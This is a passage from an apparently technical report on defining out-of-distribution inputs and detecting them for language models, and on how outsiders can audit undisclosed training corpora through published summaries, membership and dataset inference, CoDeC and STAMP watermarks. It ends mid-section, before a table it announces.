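Lin and colleagues' own benchmark avoids the plain version of this circularity but is still partly circular. It tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Since the training data of most such models are unavailable, Lin and colleagues define an object in an image as OOD if the models probably did not learn it well in training. They expect this of objects that are barely related to the picture's main subject or that appear in an unusual form.

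To find such objects, they use contrastive models, which score how well an image x matches a description c. In theory, the ideal score rises and falls with the pointwise mutual information

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c))]

which is high when the image and the description occur together much more often than they would by chance. Objects with anomalous scores become candidates. If several contrastive models agree on a candidate it goes into the "hard" set, and if they disagree it goes into the "simple" set. After some human checking, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. The ten vision-language models that Lin and colleagues tested did markedly worse on these than on ID examples.

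The models used to select the questions were different from the models tested, so the result was not true by definition, but it is still not very surprising. If a spoon is half hidden at the edge of a photograph, a contrastive model will give "spoon" a low score because little of it is visible, and other models will have difficulty for the same reason. This might remain true even if they were trained on millions of photographs of half-hidden spoons.

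Lin and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their examples are OOD. The first is that performance falls consistently on both open and closed models. This reasoning is circular, because it treats failure as evidence of OOD status. The second is that the examples are statistically equivalent to a set of OOD examples from the training side. The third and most direct is that the benchmark has negligible semantic overlap with the training corpora of open-source models. That check does not depend on models failing, but it requires access to the corpora, so only the developer can repeat it for a closed model.

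### Predicting failure from other features

The circularity disappears if researchers select the suspect inputs by a feature they can measure without looking at the model's errors. *At the Edge of Understanding* did this with its toy model, counting misspelt stories as OOD whether or not the model coped with them. A prompt's length, date or distance from a reference set could also be used. An experiment can then refute the claim that the model makes more errors as the chosen feature increases.

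*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. These methods use the model's confidence, the distance between the new data and the training data in the model's internal representation, or how often several models agree. In one agreement-based method, auxiliary models vote on each input, and the original model is probably wrong where it disagrees with the majority.

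For some closed models, outsiders can use confidence and agreement between models, but they can't measure distance from the training data without that data. None of these methods is reliable under every kind of shift. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers divided images by how much blue they contained, which changed the balance between rare and dominant features. Agreement between models then stopped tracking accuracy. Yu and colleagues also note that few papers specify which shifts their method can handle.

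A feature that predicts failure well may have nothing to do with familiarity. Models make more errors when multiplying longer numbers, but so do people with pencil and paper. To show that unfamiliarity is responsible, a researcher would have to compare equally difficult inputs that differ in how often similar ones appear in the training data. Without that comparison, reporting that a model makes more mistakes with longer numbers is more informative than reporting that it makes mistakes on OOD inputs, because users then know what to avoid.

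### Combining pretraining and task data

Yu and colleagues propose a definition that covers more of what a model has learned. When developers fine-tune a pretrained model for a task, researchers usually measure shift against the task data alone. But the pretraining corpus may have included some of the test data, or data much like it. A drop in performance may then reflect the shift between the test data and the pretraining and task data combined.

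On several OOD tests with images, researchers got better results by freezing a pretrained network and training only a simple classifier on top than by fine-tuning the whole network. The simple approach also beat some algorithms designed for OOD generalization. These results suggest that much of the success came from what the network had learned in pretraining, so the tests were not measuring generalization from the task data alone.

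Combining a language model's pretraining and task data requires deciding how to weight them. If a developer fine-tunes on 10 million tokens after pretraining on 6 trillion, the task data make up less than 0.0002% of the total. Weighted by size, the combined distribution is practically the same as the pretraining distribution. Yet fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far out of proportion to that share, so the task data should probably have a larger weight, though there is no obvious way to choose it.

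The more basic difficulty is that the combined distribution includes the pretraining corpus, so outsiders cannot measure a shift from it when that corpus is closed. Yu and colleagues call designing a better evaluation procedure a fundamental open problem. One partial solution is to train every model from scratch on the task data, so that the reference distribution is fully known. This works for comparing training algorithms on images, but it cannot be used to study a particular chatbot, because a chatbot without its pretraining is a different model.

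### Six inputs under five definitions

The table applies the definitions above to six inputs. The author inferred the verdicts from those definitions and the earlier experiments rather than measuring them. The "corpus content" verdict depends on whether the pretraining corpus contains a match, and the "probability" verdict on a simple perplexity threshold. The "internal state" verdict depends on how the model's features compare with those for a public sample of chatbot conversations. The reference set is ordinary chatbot requests for the first five inputs and news articles for the recipe.

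| Input | Corpus content | Probability† | Internal state† | Reference set | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fnurzle question | OOD by wording, ID by content | Probably ID | Unclear | Probably ID | ID, if the answer is sensible |
| "Transom" repeated 1,700 times | Probably OOD* | ID | Depends on the score | OOD | Unclear, as no answer is plainly right |
| A paraphrased exam question | ID if the corpus contains the original* | ID | ID | ID | ID, if the answer is right |
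| The same question with typos | ID if the original and a few typos count as a match* | Closer to OOD | Closer to OOD | ID if the typos are few | OOD, if the typos cause an error |
| A question about news from after the cut-off | OOD | Probably ID | Probably ID | ID | OOD, if the answer is wrong |
| A recipe sent to a news summarizer | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID, if the summary is good |

\* Nobody outside the developer can confirm this verdict for a closed model.
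† Outsiders can fill in this column only if the developer releases the weights or, for probability, reports the prompt's token probabilities.

We can make three judgments confidently about the contents of an undisclosed corpus. We can safely assume that a model trained on much of the web has seen recipes and descriptions of glass breaking. And if the developer has stated the cut-off date correctly, the corpus cannot contain reports of later events. The exam question is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether the corpus contained one particular text or a semantic duplicate of it.

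The internal-state column has no asterisks because its entries are relative to public conversations, not to the pretraining corpus. The result for the repeated word also depends on which score is used. Its average embedding may be far from that of any normal conversation, but a score that counts active features could be low, since one word repeated many times may activate only a few.

The question about recent news may be the most worrying for a developer. As with the new tax rule, the answer is not in the model's training data, yet the question gets a low OOD score from perplexity, internal state and the reference set. A developer could catch the problem without the corpus or a detector by comparing the date of the event with the model's cut-off date.

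## What can outsiders learn about an undisclosed training corpus?

Outsiders can read what the developer publishes about the training data and test the model's behaviour for traces of particular texts. Published descriptions are usually too general to show whether the model was trained on a given text. Behavioural tests are more specific, but most need comparison texts that the model was not trained on, and these are hard to identify without the corpus.

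### What developers publish

Developers often release a system card or model card with a new model. These usually describe the training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed collections and synthetic text. Some releases come with less documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the model card and report for Gemini 2.5.

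*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. The fall partly reflects stricter criteria, since the researchers tightened the requirements for several indicators (Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, a Brazilian news report from October 2026, still presents the 2025 scores as the latest. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. DeepSeek and Meta scored low even though they release model weights. The index can direct a reader to companies that publish more, but its scores do not show which texts a corpus contains.

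The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers every training stage and follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table shows how much the summary's main entries reveal about a particular text.

| Subject | What the developer must publish | What it reveals about a particular text |
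|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more (or an approximate size in another unit) | Nothing |
| Large public datasets | The name of each and, where possible, a link | Anyone can search the dataset, but the developer may have used only part of it |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | The developer used something from the site, but not necessarily this page |
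| Licensed collections | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media | Nothing |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Nothing directly |
| Latest collection date | A month and year | The corpus cannot contain later texts, unless training continued on new data |

The size ranges are so wide that Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens fall in the same range as a corpus a thousandth of that size. Developers also don't have to publish the exact mix of sources, so a reader can't work out how often a page was repeated or how much weight the developer gave to science.

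If a website is missing from the list, that is weak evidence that the developer did not use it, because developers can leave out 90% of the domains they scraped, and small companies can list even fewer. The European Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted site, but this is voluntary. The Commission also says developers need not give details of specific works, because the law requires only a summary.

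The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will not check individual works. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013 also requires a summary. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws will not produce accountability while the practices and reasoning behind the datasets stay hidden. A summary of a dataset's composition helps someone find out whether a particular text was in the training data only if it names a collection that the person can search.

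Developers themselves may not know their data well. On 8 October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported on its supervision of the largest developers operating there. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) lists ten that have changed their practices or promised to, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the regulator found that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training sets contained personal data. Such a developer might also struggle to say whether its corpus contains an equivalent of a particular exam question.

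### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts in the data "members" and all others "non-members".

The simplest way to guess whether a text was in the training corpus is to check whether the model's loss on it is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on the training texts. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens, or the logarithm of its perplexity. Computing the loss requires the probability of each token, which a company that offers its model only as a chat service may not report.

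Min-K% averages the loss over only the K% of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words with very low probabilities, and training on the text would have raised them. Suppose one text of ten tokens has eight with a probability of 0.5 and two with a probability of 0.001, while another has ten with a probability of 0.144. Both have an average loss of about 1.94. With K = 20, Min-K% uses only the two least probable tokens of each text and gives 6.9 for the first text and 1.94 for the second, so the second looks more like a member of the training corpus.

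A low loss can also have nothing to do with membership. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, note that a model may predict an unseen text well because it resembles many other texts. They therefore adjust the loss for how predictable the text was:

score = loss − λ × entropy

Here λ sets the size of the adjustment. A low loss is unremarkable if the model was nearly certain of every next token (low entropy), but previous exposure is a better explanation if the model spread probability over many tokens and still gave the actual ones a fairly high probability. Ke and colleagues report an average AUROC up to 3.5% better than earlier methods achieved.

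The main tests of the score used WikiMIA and StackMIA, whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after 2023. A program could do well on such tests by recognizing recent topics, without detecting any trace of training, which leaves some doubt about what the score detected.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2024. *WildTrace* credits two 2024 papers, by Duan and colleagues and by Das and colleagues, with showing that members and non-members in such tests differed in date or topic, which attacks could exploit. "Blind" classifiers, which use only the texts and not the model, could tell members from non-members. The early results are therefore weak evidence of how well membership inference works on texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them.

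### Tests with matched texts

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences in *OLMo-Detect*. They took members from nine parts of OLMo 2's training data, covering pretraining, midtraining and post-training, and non-members from the same sources but outside the training data. They matched the two groups on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and text quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the corpus. A blind classifier then had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

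Of the 18 methods tested on these texts, two tied for the best average AUROC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. This comparison is meant to keep repetitive text from being mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict.

An AUROC of 0.68 is well above chance but too low to determine reliably whether a particular text was in the corpus. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members would correctly flag only about 16% of members. The 0.68 may also be slightly inflated, because the filter removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the corpus. Members could still have many near-copies there, which would make them easier to predict.

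The type of text affected detection more than the training stage did. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect, which explains why the methods did best on midtraining data. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but was no better on the 32-billion-parameter model.

Shi and colleagues also made a version with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. The AUROC of methods that use no labelled examples then changed by up to 0.42, enough to make a method that performs at chance look almost perfect.

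*WildTrace* tested post-training data. It trained an Olmo 3 base model on 2.15 million example answers, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Before each stage, it set aside 250 examples each of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general questions as non-members. The members were examples of the same kinds that stayed in the training data.

The best of the 12 main methods, a variant of Min-K%, had an average AUROC of 0.529. Blind classifiers did about as well on the same texts, averaging between 0.52 and 0.53 when the best of nine was chosen for each task, so there is little reason to think the method detected training at all. It did better on general questions from instruction tuning (0.618), where training directly raises the probability of the example answers. It scored 0.544 on general questions from preference training and 0.470 on those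 from reinforcement learning.

Results from small experiments did not carry over to this scale. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.80 after training on only 10,000 examples, but 0.50 after training on 100,000. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model helped, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 for 10,000 examples and 0.73 for 100,000, but this did not work well after the full post-training.

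The researchers also used the small-scale model to compare two groups of texts it had never trained on, general questions and coding problems. A perplexity score separated them with an AUROC of 0.908. Anyone who had labelled one group "members" would have wrongly reported that the score was excellent at detecting training data.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests a whole suspect set, such as all the questions in a benchmark, because a signal too weak to classify one text may still be detectable across many. The auditor needs a reference set of similar texts that the model has not seen.

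The auditor first computes several membership scores for every text, such as loss and Min-K%. A simple classifier learns from half of the texts how to combine these scores into one. The auditor then uses the other half for a t-test, which compares the average combined score of the suspect set (m_s) with that of the reference set (m_r):

t = (m_s − m_r) / √(v_s/n_s + v_r/n_r)

Here v_s and v_r are the variances of the scores in the two sets, and n_s and n_r are the numbers of texts in them. If higher scores indicate membership, a large t means the suspect set looks more like training data. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set.

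Suppose the average scores of two sets of texts differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for single texts is about 0.53, roughly what the best method achieved in *WildTrace*. With 100 texts in each set, t is 0.71 and p is about 0.24, which is weak evidence. With 1,000 in each, t is 2.24 and p is about 0.013.

But pooling also makes any other difference between the sets easier to detect. If the reference questions are slightly harder, which lowers their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the p-value will be just as small even if the model trained on neither set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) explains that the p-value is meaningful only if the reference set is unseen and comes from the same distribution as the suspect set.

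One way to test whether a closed model trained on some exam questions is to compare its results on them with its results on similar questions that it did not train on. This is circular, because the auditor must already know that the second set is absent from the corpus. New questions are probably absent, but they may differ in topic or style. Older questions from the same exam may be better matched, but they may also have leaked into the corpus. If the model trained on both sets, the test will find no difference between them.

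Methods that judge single texts have a similar problem, because someone has to choose the threshold. In an experiment with the small-scale model, *WildTrace* compared ways of setting thresholds for detecting coding examples. Thresholds based on other coding examples whose membership was known gave an average accuracy of 72%. Thresholds based on other kinds of text gave 67–69%, and methods that needed no labelled texts gave at most 64%.

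Post-hoc dataset inference is meant to avoid the circularity by generating the reference set. The auditor trains a small language model on part of the suspect set and uses it to write new endings for the remaining texts. These synthetic endings serve as the reference set for the real ones. Because the two sets will differ somewhat anyway, the auditor trains one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the audited model's membership scores. If the second classifier separates the sets significantly better, the auditor concludes that the audited model was trained on the real texts. The method works only if the synthetic endings are convincing.

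### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called CoDeC that needs no reference set. It checks whether the model predicts a text better after seeing another example from the same dataset.

If a dataset is new to the model, an example shows it the format and vocabulary, so its predictions usually improve. If the model trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt the recall of memorized text. For each text x, CoDeC measures the average log-probability of the tokens with and without another example placed in front:

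Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative. If an example makes prediction worse for 85 out of 100 texts, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for instance because their texts are so varied that seeing one doesn't improve prediction of another.

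On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for loss. However, the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cut-offs, so they also differed from the seen ones in date and content.

Other experiments suggest that CoDeC detects familiarity with a type of text rather than the presence of particular texts. Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also led to high CoDeC scores for MMLU questions it had not seen. During OLMo 7B's training, the scores of the training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed fairly stable until training ended at step 477,000. At step 10,000, the model had completed about 2% of its training, so it probably had not yet seen most of the texts that received high scores.

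This is a weakness for proving that a benchmark leaked, but it may be an advantage for deciding whether inputs are ID, since held-out items from a familiar source also count as ID. CoDeC could therefore give better evidence about a type of input than a perfect test for exact membership would. The score is not a direct measure of typicality, because it also depends on how varied the dataset is. It also cannot classify a single prompt, because it describes a whole dataset and needs about 100 examples for a stable estimate.

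### How often these tests are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. For most of the models, they knew whether the training data included the datasets in question. Of the 335 results they could check, 201 (60%) were correct. Adding up the results in their tables gives these totals for each method.

| Method | Correct results | Main reason for failure |
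|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | The suspect and reference sets differed in other ways, or the signal was too weak |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Benchmarks contained too little text to generate a convincing reference set |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Seen and unseen parts of the same dataset got similar scores |

The totals count CoDeC's inconclusive results as incorrect. Even so, 60% is a poor result. At least 214 of the 335 cases involved data the model had not trained on, so always answering "not in the training data" would have been right more often than the three methods together.

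Dataset inference did best where its assumptions held. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, and took the reference texts from the part of the Pile that its creators had held out. With 2,000 texts per set, 28 of 32 results were correct. In the other four, the method failed to detect training on web pages from Common Crawl.

Dataset inference was much less informative on OLMo 2. The researchers used the training and test splits of three benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU and DROP (reading comprehension). OLMo 2 had trained on only one of these, the GSM8K training split. For every model size, dataset inference flagged all three training splits and none of the test splits. It was right about GSM8K, but it would probably have flagged that training split even if OLMo 2 had never trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest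 that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

Dataset inference failed to detect training on the medical exam MedQA in any of the seven medical models tested. In a family of Polish models, it often missed training on instruction data. It also falsely identified preference data as part of the base models' training data, though that data was used only in later stages.

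Post-hoc dataset inference failed with 2,000 texts from each part of the Pile because its synthetic texts were too easy to recognize. A classifier that saw only the text separated real from synthetic endings with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, so the membership scores could add little, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. When the synthetic texts came from a generator trained on nearly all the data, the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.55 and 23 of 32 results were correct. The method can therefore work on a large collection, but a benchmark is usually too small.

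CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and held-out parts of the Pile, so half of its 32 Pile results were wrong. For OLMo 2, average scores were highest for pretraining data, lower for post-training data and lowest for benchmarks used only in evaluation, but the groups' scores overlapped too much to classify individual datasets reliably.

Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve some of these results. They conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of what went into the training data.

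### Tokenizers, cut-off dates and unprompted samples

One weaker clue is the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary from strings that occur often in a sample of text, so a token for a long, unusual string suggests that the string was common in that sample. But the sample may differ from the pretraining corpus, and many developers reuse an existing tokenizer. We also can't tell from a token which documents contained the string.

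A knowledge cut-off is the date after which a model has no information from its training data. Developers often state one, and outsiders can estimate an effective cut-off by asking the model about events from successive months and seeing when its answers get worse. The effective date may be earlier than the stated one, because people keep writing about an event for years and a corpus collected soon afterwards contains only the first reports. It can also vary by subject. The EU summary gives a single latest date for all the data, so a small set of recent post-training examples could make that date much later than most of the pretraining text.

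Even an accurate estimate describes what the model can recall rather than what the corpus contains. Models often fail to use rare facts from their training data, as OLMo 2 did, so a wrong answer about a minor event is poor evidence that the corpus contains no report of it. If the system can search the web, a correct answer is also poor evidence that the corpus contains one.

Text that a model generates without a prompt can also give clues about its training data. In a 2024 blog post, Beren gave several models only the token that marks the start of a text and recorded the most likely continuation. The base version of Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice mathematics question with its answer. Beren thought this unlikely to come from an ordinary web corpus and inferred that Meta had included instruction-like data in pretraining. A version of OLMo whose developers had disclosed using such data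 produced a question about programming.

Other models did not fit the pattern. JetMoE produced C code, although its developers had also disclosed adding such data late in pretraining. A version of Mistral fine-tuned on instructions, code and mathematics wrote an article about building a birdhouse. Google's Gemma only repeated its opening marker. As the all-"a" string shows, the most probable text may not be typical of its source. Beren therefore suggested drawing many random samples instead. These could reveal common types of training text but would rarely show whether a particular document was in the corpus.

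### Texts marked before release

Authors can get much stronger evidence if they prepare before publishing. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a method that gives them a suitable reference set.

The author has a language model rewrite each text several times, with a different watermark in each version. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice. For each word the model generates, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly raises the probability of the words on one list. The author publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private.

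Later, the author measures a model's perplexity on all the versions. For text i, the difference is

d_i = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

If the model never trained on the public versions, it has no reason to prefer them and the differences should average about zero. If it did, the public versions should have lower perplexity. With n texts, the author tests this with

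t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. A strongly negative t is evidence that the model trained on the published versions. Comparing versions of the same text also removes most of the variation between easy and difficult texts, which makes the test more sensitive.

This avoids the circularity of dataset inference. The author knows the private versions are unseen because nobody else has had them, and the random choice ensures that the public versions don't differ systematically from the private ones. Rastogi and colleagues checked for such differences with a blind classifier, which could not distinguish versions with different watermarks.

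They inserted marked versions of four benchmarks into a corpus of 6.7 billion tokens and continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on it. Each test question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the corpus. The table shows the p-values. Ordinary dataset inference used other unseen questions from the same benchmark as its reference set.

| Benchmark | STAMP | STAMP without watermarks | Dataset inference |
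|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.71 |

The test gave no false alarms at the 5% level, either on a model that had not trained on the marked questions or on other questions with the same watermark. Models scored about the same on the marked benchmarks as on the originals. In a small study, researchers reviewed 40 rewritten abstracts of their own papers and found that 28 were acceptable or better than the original, 11 needed minor changes, and one needed major changes.

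In two further tests, STAMP detected abstracts from a conference and posts from the newsletter AI Snake Oil. The researchers had again added these texts to the training data themselves, so the results do not show that any commercial developer used them.

It is also uncertain how well STAMP would work on a commercial model. The signal weakened as the corpus grew, although only slowly beyond 4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is almost 900 times as large as the one in the experiment. Larger models memorize more, which could compensate. STAMP requires token probabilities and does not work on texts that are already public. The watermark may be lost if a developer trains only on a paraphrase of the marked text, and tests based on wording mostly miss such semantic duplicates.

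### Proof of presence and proof of absence

A very low p-value from STAMP is strong evidence that a model trained on the marked collection. It does not show that the corpus contained every text in the collection, because a large enough share could produce the same result. Ordinary dataset inference gives weaker evidence, since a small p-value may reflect some other difference between the tested texts and the reference set. Even a word-for-word completion does not prove that the passage itself was in the corpus, because the model may have learned it from near-duplicates, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

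It is harder to get evidence that a model was not trained on a set of texts. A high p-value may mean only that the test was too weak to detect the training. In the earlier example, where scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, a test with 100 texts in each set and a significance level of 10% would fail to detect the training about 72% of the time. With 1,000 texts in each set, it would still fail about 17% of the time.

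Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3, whose training data are not fully public, on the training split of GSM8K. Dataset inference flagged that split for the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but not for Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. The difference between the families is some evidence for this, but dataset inference missed known training on MedQA in all seven medical models, two of which were versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

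The best evidence that a text is absent from a training corpus usually comes from the text's history. A model cannot have trained on a document that never left its author's computer, or on one written after the model's developer stopped collecting data, so dates are useful for choosing test inputs. But the corpus may still contain a semantic duplicate of an absent text, so absence does not prove that the text is OOD.

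## What does a detector's score mean when the training data are unknown?

Testing an OOD detector requires inputs labelled ID or OOD. Outsiders often cannot label inputs this way for a closed model, so researchers usually treat everything in one dataset as ID and everything in another as OOD. A high AUROC then shows that the detector can tell the two datasets apart. Whether it also shows that the detector recognizes text unlike the model's training data depends on what the model trained on.

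### The usual test

Most evaluations follow roughly the same steps:

1. The researchers choose a model and name one dataset as ID.
2. They use part of this dataset to calibrate the detector, for example to compute the mean and covariance for a Mahalanobis distance.
3. They score another part, which neither the model nor the detector has seen, and set a threshold that accepts 95% of it.
4. They name a different dataset as OOD and score it. The share that the detector accepts is the FPR95.
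5. They compute the AUROC from both sets of scores. This step needs no threshold, because the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account.

Three of these steps use knowledge of the training data. Step 1 assumes that the ID dataset represents the training distribution, and step 4 assumes that the OOD dataset does not. Step 3 assumes that the model never trained on the held-out texts. If it had memorized them, they would score as more familiar than new texts from the same source. The threshold would then be too strict, and the detector would flag more than 5% of ordinary ID inputs.

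Choosing the settings for many detectors also requires a guess about what OOD inputs look like. Hofmann and colleagues chose the settings of AP-OOD by checking which version best separated the ID texts from an auxiliary dataset, which for the news summarizer was C4, a public web corpus. Web pages are a reasonable stand-in for OOD text when the reference distribution is BBC news, but they would be a poor one for a chatbot that has probably trained on many of the same pages.

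### How wrong labels change the AUROC

Suppose that a fraction c of the texts labelled OOD are really ID, and a fraction d of the texts labelled ID are really OOD. Let A be the AUROC that the detector would have with correct labels. If mislabelled texts score like the rest of their true group, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (1 − c − d)

We can see where this comes from by drawing one text at random from each labelled set. The pair belongs to one of four types, and the table shows how common each type is when A = 0.95, c = 0.3 and d = 0.2.

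| Text labelled OOD is really | Text labelled ID is really | Share of pairs | Probability that the text labelled OOD scores as more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | ID | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.95 |
| ID | OOD | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.05 |
| OOD | OOD | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.5 |
| ID | ID | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.532 + 0.003 + 0.070 + 0.120 = 0.725, so an excellent detector looks mediocre. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) models wrong labels this way, as two different mixtures of the same two groups. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the relation between the clean and corrupted versions of the metric to limit how wrong a classifier trained on such labels can be.

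We cannot recover A from the measured AUROC without knowing c + d. A measured value of 0.725 is compatible with all of these:

| c + d | True AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 |
| 0.10 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 |
| 0.40 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 |
| 0.55 | 1.000 |

If c + d = 1, the measured AUROC is 0.5 however good the detector is. This happens, for example, when both datasets are entirely ID (c = 1 and d = 0).

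Wrong labels do less harm to comparisons between detectors. As long as c + d is less than 1, the detector with the higher true AUROC also has the higher measured one. *On Symmetric Losses* credits work from 2015 with showing that the same classifier maximizes AUROC under the corrupted labels as under the clean ones. But wrong labels shrink the differences between detectors. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.725 and 0.675, a difference that a small test may not detect.

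Labelling errors can distort FPR95 even more. With the same error rates, only 80% of the texts labelled ID are really ID, so to accept 95% of them, a perfect detector must also accept three quarters of the OOD texts mislabelled as ID. At that threshold, it accepts the 30% of the "OOD" set that is really ID and three quarters of the other 70%. Its FPR95 is therefore 82.5%, although it never ranks an OOD text as more familiar than an ID one.

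The assumption that mislabelled texts score like their true group is an approximation. A company report with hundreds of copies in the corpus may score as more familiar than typical ID text, while one with only a semantic duplicate may score between the two groups. The formula also needs a yes-or-no definition of ID, but familiarity seems to be a matter of degree.

### The same problem in image benchmarks

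*In or Out?* (2023) found that most OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, included images wrongly labeled OOD because they contained objects from those classes. Good detectors often recognized these objects and correctly accepted the images as ID, but the benchmarks counted this as a mistake. The benchmarks therefore underestimated the detectors, especially the better ones.

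*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors with one recent classifier. On 11 popular OOD test sets in their original form, the best FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% across the sets. On the 2,715 images that remained after people checked these sets for ImageNet classes, the best FPR95 was 12.2%. The results before and after cleaning are not directly comparable because the cleaned images form a single merged set.

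Clean labels do not always make a test easier. Most evaluations treat ImageNet's validation set as entirely ID, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces 655 OOD images taken from it. The best detector accepted 65.0% of them as ID. These images are an example of the second kind of error, d, although they make up only about 1% of the set.

People found these errors by checking the pictures against a list of classes. Clean OOD sets were hard to build because ImageNet-1K's classes already cover a fair share of what appears in ordinary photographs. A web corpus covers a far larger share of what people write, and outsiders have no list of its contents to check against.

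### Separating datasets by topic or format

Two datasets usually differ in many ways besides their familiarity to a model, and a detector can score well by detecting any of these differences. Suppose the OOD set consists of tweets and the ID set consists of encyclopedia articles. A rule flags every text that contains an @ or a hashtag. If it flags 80% of the tweets and 1% of the articles, its AUROC is about 0.90, counting ties as half.

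The rule doesn't use the language model, so its AUROC would be the same for a model trained on many tweets as well as encyclopedia articles. For that model, both datasets are ID (c = 1 and d = 0). A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would score 0.5 on this test, lower than the rule. The result about comparisons between detectors doesn't hold here, because the rule gives tweets high scores whether or not they are OOD.

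Tests of membership inference have the same weakness, as *WildTrace* found when it took the non-members from other domains.

The next three evaluations tested generative language models, but they differ in what "ID" meant and in how well the researchers could justify the OOD labels.

### LLaMA and cosine distance

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four of Meta's LLaMA models, ranging from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Much of the work used the models without fine-tuning. The detector measured the cosine distance between the embedding of a text's last token and those of in-distribution examples.

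In the "far" tests, the ID and OOD texts came from different datasets. The ID set was either SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) or 20 Newsgroups (posts from online discussions), and the OOD sets included questions, image captions and sentences for translation. In the "near" tests, all the texts were requests to a banking or travel assistant. Half the request types counted as ID and the other half as OOD. The table shows the results for cosine distance without fine-tuning.

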